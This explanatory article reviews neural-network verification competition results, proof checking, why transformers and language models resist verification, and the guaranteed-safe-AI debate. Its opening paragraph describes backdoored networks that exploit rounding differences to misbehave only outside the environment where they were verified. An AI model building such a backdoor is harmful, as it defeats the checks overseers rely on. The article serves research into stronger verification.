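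An attacker can exploit differences in rounding. In 64-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1, but in 32-bit arithmetic it equals 0. An attacker can build such a calculation into a network so that it misbehaves only when it runs in a different environment from the one in which it was verified. Szasz's presentation describes working backdoors of this kind. A proof with a comfortable margin probably covers the rounding errors in an ordinary network, but a margin gives much less protection if the network comes from an untrusted source, because the network can turn a tiny difference into a large one.

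### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier could also be required to write down its proof so that a separate, much simpler program can check it. For the two-neuron network, the proof would record the split at x = 0, the linear bound for each half, and the multiplier that cancels x in that bound (0.5 for the left half and 1 for the right). Both bounds then come to −0.5, which is above the required −0.6.

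The checker has to confirm that the two cases cover the whole range, that the straight lines bound the ReLUs, and that the sums are right. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the split or the multipliers, so bugs in that difficult search can't cause a false proof to be accepted, as long as the checker is correct. A checker can also calculate with exact fractions, which removes rounding errors from the proof itself.

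The drawback is that the verifier has to record every case and the checker must go through them all. A hard instance can require a very large number of cases. GPU verifiers also get much of their speed from low-precision arithmetic, so some of their bounds might narrowly fail an exact check even though the property is true.

A valid proof would still leave two gaps. It would normally ignore rounding, so the network in use could behave differently from the ideal one in the proof. The verifier could also have misread the property from the file, and the proof would then be about the wrong property. Until 2026, there was no standard program for reading the VNN-LIB format, and each team wrote its own, which differed slightly in what they accepted. Version 2.0, released that year, has a formal grammar and ready-made readers in several programming languages, and the organisers want to use only this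 version from the next competition.

Ladner and colleagues say that requiring proofs for "verified" answers is a longer-term goal. They cite a growing body of research, including Omri Isac and colleagues' *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) and *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, which two of NeuralSAT's developers wrote with Matthew Dwyer. In the meantime, the organisers are considering stricter tests of soundness, and plan to explore scoring benchmarks such as SAT ReLU against their known answers. A verifier would then lose points for wrongly answering "verified" even if no other verifier had found the counterexample.

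## How large and complex are the networks that can be verified, and does this reach today's AI?

The largest network in the 2026 competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in the VGG-16 benchmark, but 123 of 200 on vision transformers with only about 70,000 parameters. Size alone therefore predicts difficulty poorly, as these selected regular-track results from Ladner and colleagues show.

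| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN | Settled by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stability (LSNC) | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 | 70 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 36 of 45 | 1 of 45 |
| cifar100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 | 119 of 200 |
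| Two-level lattice | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 15 of 18 |

### Why a small network can be harder than a large one

How hard a network is to verify depends a lot on how many of its ReLUs are undecided, meaning that their input could be either positive or negative. In the two-neuron example, x ranged from −1 to 1 and both ReLUs were undecided. If x ranges only from 0.1 to 0.2, both are always on. The network then computes x − 0.5, and the bounds are exact without any split.

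This helps to explain the result on VGG-16. Some of its 18 properties allow changes to a single pixel and others to the whole image. A change to a few pixels should leave most of the network's ReLUs fixed on or off. Similarly, α,β-CROWN settled 99 of 100 instances in the MetaRoom benchmark, which tests image classifiers with up to 7.4 million parameters against camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

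A network can even be made harder to verify without changing what it calculates. Suppose that a neuron's input z always lies between 1 and 3, so its ReLU passes z on unchanged. The expression 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) gives the same result but contains two undecided ReLUs. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen's benchmark ReluSplitter uses this general idea to turn existing instances into harder ones.

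The number of inputs also affects how hard a network is to verify. With two inputs, a verifier can cut the input region into small pieces and check each one, which is why even a sampling program like SobolBox could handle the lattice networks. With 3,072 inputs, halving the range of each would give 2³⁰⁷² pieces, so the verifier has to split on neurons instead. But a network with few inputs can still be hard to verify. On the 275-parameter drone benchmark, only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved anything. The benchmark's properties compare a quantity before and after a short time step, and the two values are probably so close that loose bounds can't separate them.

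#### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. Their attention layers compare pieces of the input by multiplying numbers calculated from each piece. A function called softmax then turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1.

Products are hard to bound tightly when both factors depend on the same input. Let q = 1 + x and k = 1 − x, with x between −1 and 1. Each factor lies between 0 and 2, so interval bounds allow a product of up to 4, but the true product, 1 − x², never exceeds 1. Splitting at x = 0 lowers the bound to 2, and further splits bring it closer to 1 without reaching it. A ReLU, by contrast, becomes exactly linear after one split. GenBaB, the α,β-CROWN team's method for curved functions, has to handle this remaining gap.

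Softmax has a similar problem, because its weights depend on one another. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three weights in the ranges 0.5–0.7, 0.3–0.5 and 0.2–0.4. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two weights to be equal at 0.5. But the weights must add up to 1 and the third is at least 0.2, so the first two add up to at most 0.8. Since the first is at least 0.5, the second can't exceed 0.3. A verifier that ignores the sum would fail to prove that the first weight is larger than the second. *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation* (Winninger, Urban and Wei, 2025) points out that zonotopes, the shapes that PyRAT and CORA use, also can't represent softmax precisely.

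The competition's vision transformers are deliberately simple. They have two or three layers and divide each small photograph into 4 or 16 patches. The proposers also replaced the usual layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity that depends on the input, with batch normalisation, which uses fixed numbers once training is over. The allowed change is 1/255, a single brightness step per colour value. Even so, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 properties undecided. (ACT's disputed answers would settle all of them.)

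The traffic-sign networks are hard to verify for a different reason. They are binarised, so many of their internal values can only be −1 or +1. If a neuron's input could be slightly negative or slightly positive, its output could be either −1 or +1, and a tiny uncertainty in one layer becomes the largest possible uncertainty in the next. This helps explain the lack of proofs on this benchmark, although α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 properties, so at most nine were true.

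### Solve rates are not robustness rates

On the benchmark proposed by the CORA team, α,β-CROWN settled 152 of 180 instances, or 84%, but 127 of its answers were counterexamples. Proposers also select instances for difficulty. For the vision transformers, they removed images with known counterexamples and images that a simple bounds calculation could verify. The remaining cases are hard, and we can infer little from them about how the network behaves on an ordinary photograph.

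Konstantin Kaulen's benchmark Challenging Certified Training is much more informative, because the 2026 report also includes results on the unfiltered test images. Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method designed to make them provably robust, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves robustness.

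| Images and ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

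A better verifier would hardly help at 8/255, because only 1.3% of the properties timed out. Certified accuracy could therefore rise to about 37% at most. For roughly another 20% of the images, the standard network classified the original correctly but a counterexample exists. Training for robustness also lowers ordinary accuracy, since networks trained without regard to robustness classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Brix and colleagues already described this loss as severe in their overview of the first three editions.

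At 2/255, the verifier's timeouts limit the results more, because we can't tell whether the wide or the standard network is more robust until the timed-out cases are resolved. The verifier certified 60.3% of properties for the wide network and 66.0% for the standard one, but if every timed-out property were true, those figures would be 74.6% and 72.6%. Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 properties timed out, after nearly 35 days of total running time.

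For the competition, Kaulen chose 60 of these properties, including 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, or 63%, compared with 95% of the full set. It had less time per instance in the competition, about six minutes on average, but most of the difference probably comes from which properties were chosen.

### From VGG-16 to language models

The largest network in the 2020 competition had 855,600 parameters. According to Brix and colleagues, the maximum rose to 42 million in 2021 and to 138 million in 2022, when VGG-16 was added. VGG-16 was still the largest network in 2026, but the benchmarks have become more varied since 2022. There were 12 scored benchmarks in 2022, 25 in 2025 according to Kaulen and colleagues, and 30 in 2026. They now include image generators, an object detector and transformers. The new version of the VNN-LIB format can also express properties that involve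 several networks at once.

Kimi K2, Moonshot's 2025 open-weight language model, has about a trillion parameters, some 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. Memory is an obstacle at this scale. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that standard implementations of bound propagation have to fit all their matrices on a single GPU, and they adapt techniques from the training of large models to spread the work over several.

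More memory won't be enough, though. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 124 million parameters, fewer than VGG-16, and nobody has verified it in a comparable way. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that verifiers don't yet scale to the full model. Instead, they took single layers of GPT-2 and bounded how far the simplified stand-ins that researchers use to interpret a layer can deviate from the real one when words are replaced by synonyms. They found a substantial gap at every layer, and retraining the stand-in for one layer reduced that layer's gap by about 90%.

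Ladner and Althoff hope to join such results into a proof about the whole model. Each block of the network would get a box of allowed inputs, and the verifier would have to show that each block's outputs always fit into the next block's box. So far they don't fit, and for one layer of GPT-2 the box was about five times too small. NeuralSAT's developers are also working on GPT-style models, in *ZonoGPT: Towards an Abstract Domain for Verifying Large GPT Models* (2026).

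Zhang and colleagues did check the whole of GPT-2 small, asking whether its next word stays the same when the numbers that represent the input change slightly. There are two reasons for caution about this result:

- To get through all the layers, the method approximates the network by a linear function and has to limit the error of doing so. For the end-to-end checks, it estimates that error from samples and doubles it as a safety margin. Zhang and colleagues call their results sound, and attacks found no counterexample in 450 tests, but a doubled estimate is not a guaranteed upper limit.
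- The changes are extremely small. By the paper's own calibration, changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token (a word or part of a word). A set that small contains no other text at all.

Larger changes raise another problem, because the model may not be robust to them, and no verifier can prove a property that is false. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21% of cases.

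Text also lacks a convenient description of "nearby" inputs, whereas for images a box around the pixel values works fairly well. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. A proof therefore needs a compact description of the texts it covers, and nobody has one for a set such as "all requests for help with a crime". A language model also generates its answer one token at a time and reads each token back in, so a guarantee about one step covers only a small part of its behaviour.

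### What the proofs are about

Even a much faster verifier would need a formal property to prove. Most properties in the competition express local robustness or limit a controller's output. There is no comparable formula for whether an answer is honest, because it would have to refer to what is true and to what the model in some sense believes, and neither is a simple condition on the network's input and output numbers.

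The same difficulty arises for less ambitious properties. People state requirements in terms of the world, but a verifier needs them in terms of the network's numerical inputs and outputs. Matthew Daggitt and colleagues (2024) call this the embedding gap in *Vehicle*. The gap is small for ACAS Xu, whose inputs are quantities such as distance and speed. It is much larger for camera images, because a requirement such as "recognise a stop sign in the rain" doesn't translate into a limit on how much each pixel may change.

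In the safeNLP benchmark, the verifier checks a small text classifier but not the language model that produces its input. The sentences come from two datasets, one of questions about whether a chatbot is human and the other of medical queries. The language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, of which the benchmark uses 30 dimensions, and the classifier sorts the result into one of two classes. The benchmark's proposers generated variants of each sentence with the same meaning and drew the smallest box containing their numerical versions. The verifier must prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in that box.

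α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 662 of the 1,080 boxes, but there may be no sentence that corresponds to them. Conversely, a paraphrase that the proposers didn't think of can lie outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The guarantee may thus be both too strict and too weak for its purpose.

One way to narrow the gap is to put a model of the world in front of the network. A benchmark on aircraft taxiing does this by connecting a neural network that generates the camera's view to an image-based controller. The inputs are then the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for variations in the scene. The property can be stated in terms of where the aircraft is, and having only four inputs makes verification easier. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it doesn't apply if the real runway looks different.

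### Verifying small components

The most convincing guarantees in the competition concern small controllers. In the benchmark cersyve, each controller comes with a safety certificate, a second network that marks some states of the system as safe. The verifier has to prove two things for the entire range of states:

- Every state marked safe satisfies the safety constraints.
- From every state marked safe, the controller's next action leads to another state marked safe.

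If both hold, a system that starts in a marked state stays within the constraints forever, because each step leads to another marked state. This guarantee is far stronger than local robustness around one photograph. Three verifiers settled all 12 instances, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. The networks have just 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and the systems have two to six state variables.

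The drone benchmark LSNC works with a related idea, a Lyapunov function. This is a function V that behaves like the height of a ball in a bowl. If x is the drone's current state and x′ is its state one step later, the central condition is

V(x′) < V(x)

for every state in the region except the target. If V keeps falling in this way, and meets some further technical conditions, the drone settles at the target. α,β-CROWN proved 68 of the 80 properties and refuted the other 12. Here, too, the proof depends on a model of the world, since the proposers used a small neural network to approximate how the drone moves. Any error in that approximation lies outside the proof.

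A verified component could also guard a larger system that nobody can verify. The safeNLP proposal includes using its classifiers to filter messages before they reach a more complex model. The filter's guarantee would hold however large that model is, but it would cover only the boxes around known sentences. A controller with a certificate is a better candidate, because it can take over whenever an unverified system proposes an action that would lead out of the safe states.

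### The debate about guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues (2024) generalize this approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They propose three components: a world model that describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be probabilistic. The proof need not cover every parameter of a large network. For example, a powerful model could design a controller or a plan, and the verifier would check only that. The drone benchmark is a tiny instance of this scheme in which all three components exist.

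*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that formal verification won't extend to the dangers people worry about most. A proof applies to a model of the physical world, not to the world itself, and for many threats nobody has a good enough model. Whether a DNA sequence is dangerous depends on what it does in a human body, which is far too complex to simulate in enough detail. Dickson also doubts that AI will solve this problem in time, because better models of biology or society require data that is hard to collect as well as better reasoning.

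Nora Ammann, a co-author of the original proposal, replied to such criticisms in 2025. Supporters accept that a guarantee is only as good as its world model, as with the calculations behind a bridge. They argue that a cautious model with explicit assumptions is better than testing alone, and that the approach can start with limited tasks whose physics is well understood. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded this work through its Safeguarded AI programme.

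The competition's results partly support both sides. Engineers can write down a usable world model for a drone or an aircraft, and verifiers can now prove properties that hold over whole regions of states. This is evidence that the scheme can work for control systems, though so far only at a very small scale. Dickson's objection is much stronger for a general-purpose assistant, whose effects depend on how people respond to what it writes. Without a model of those people, even a faster verifier would have no precise statement to prove.
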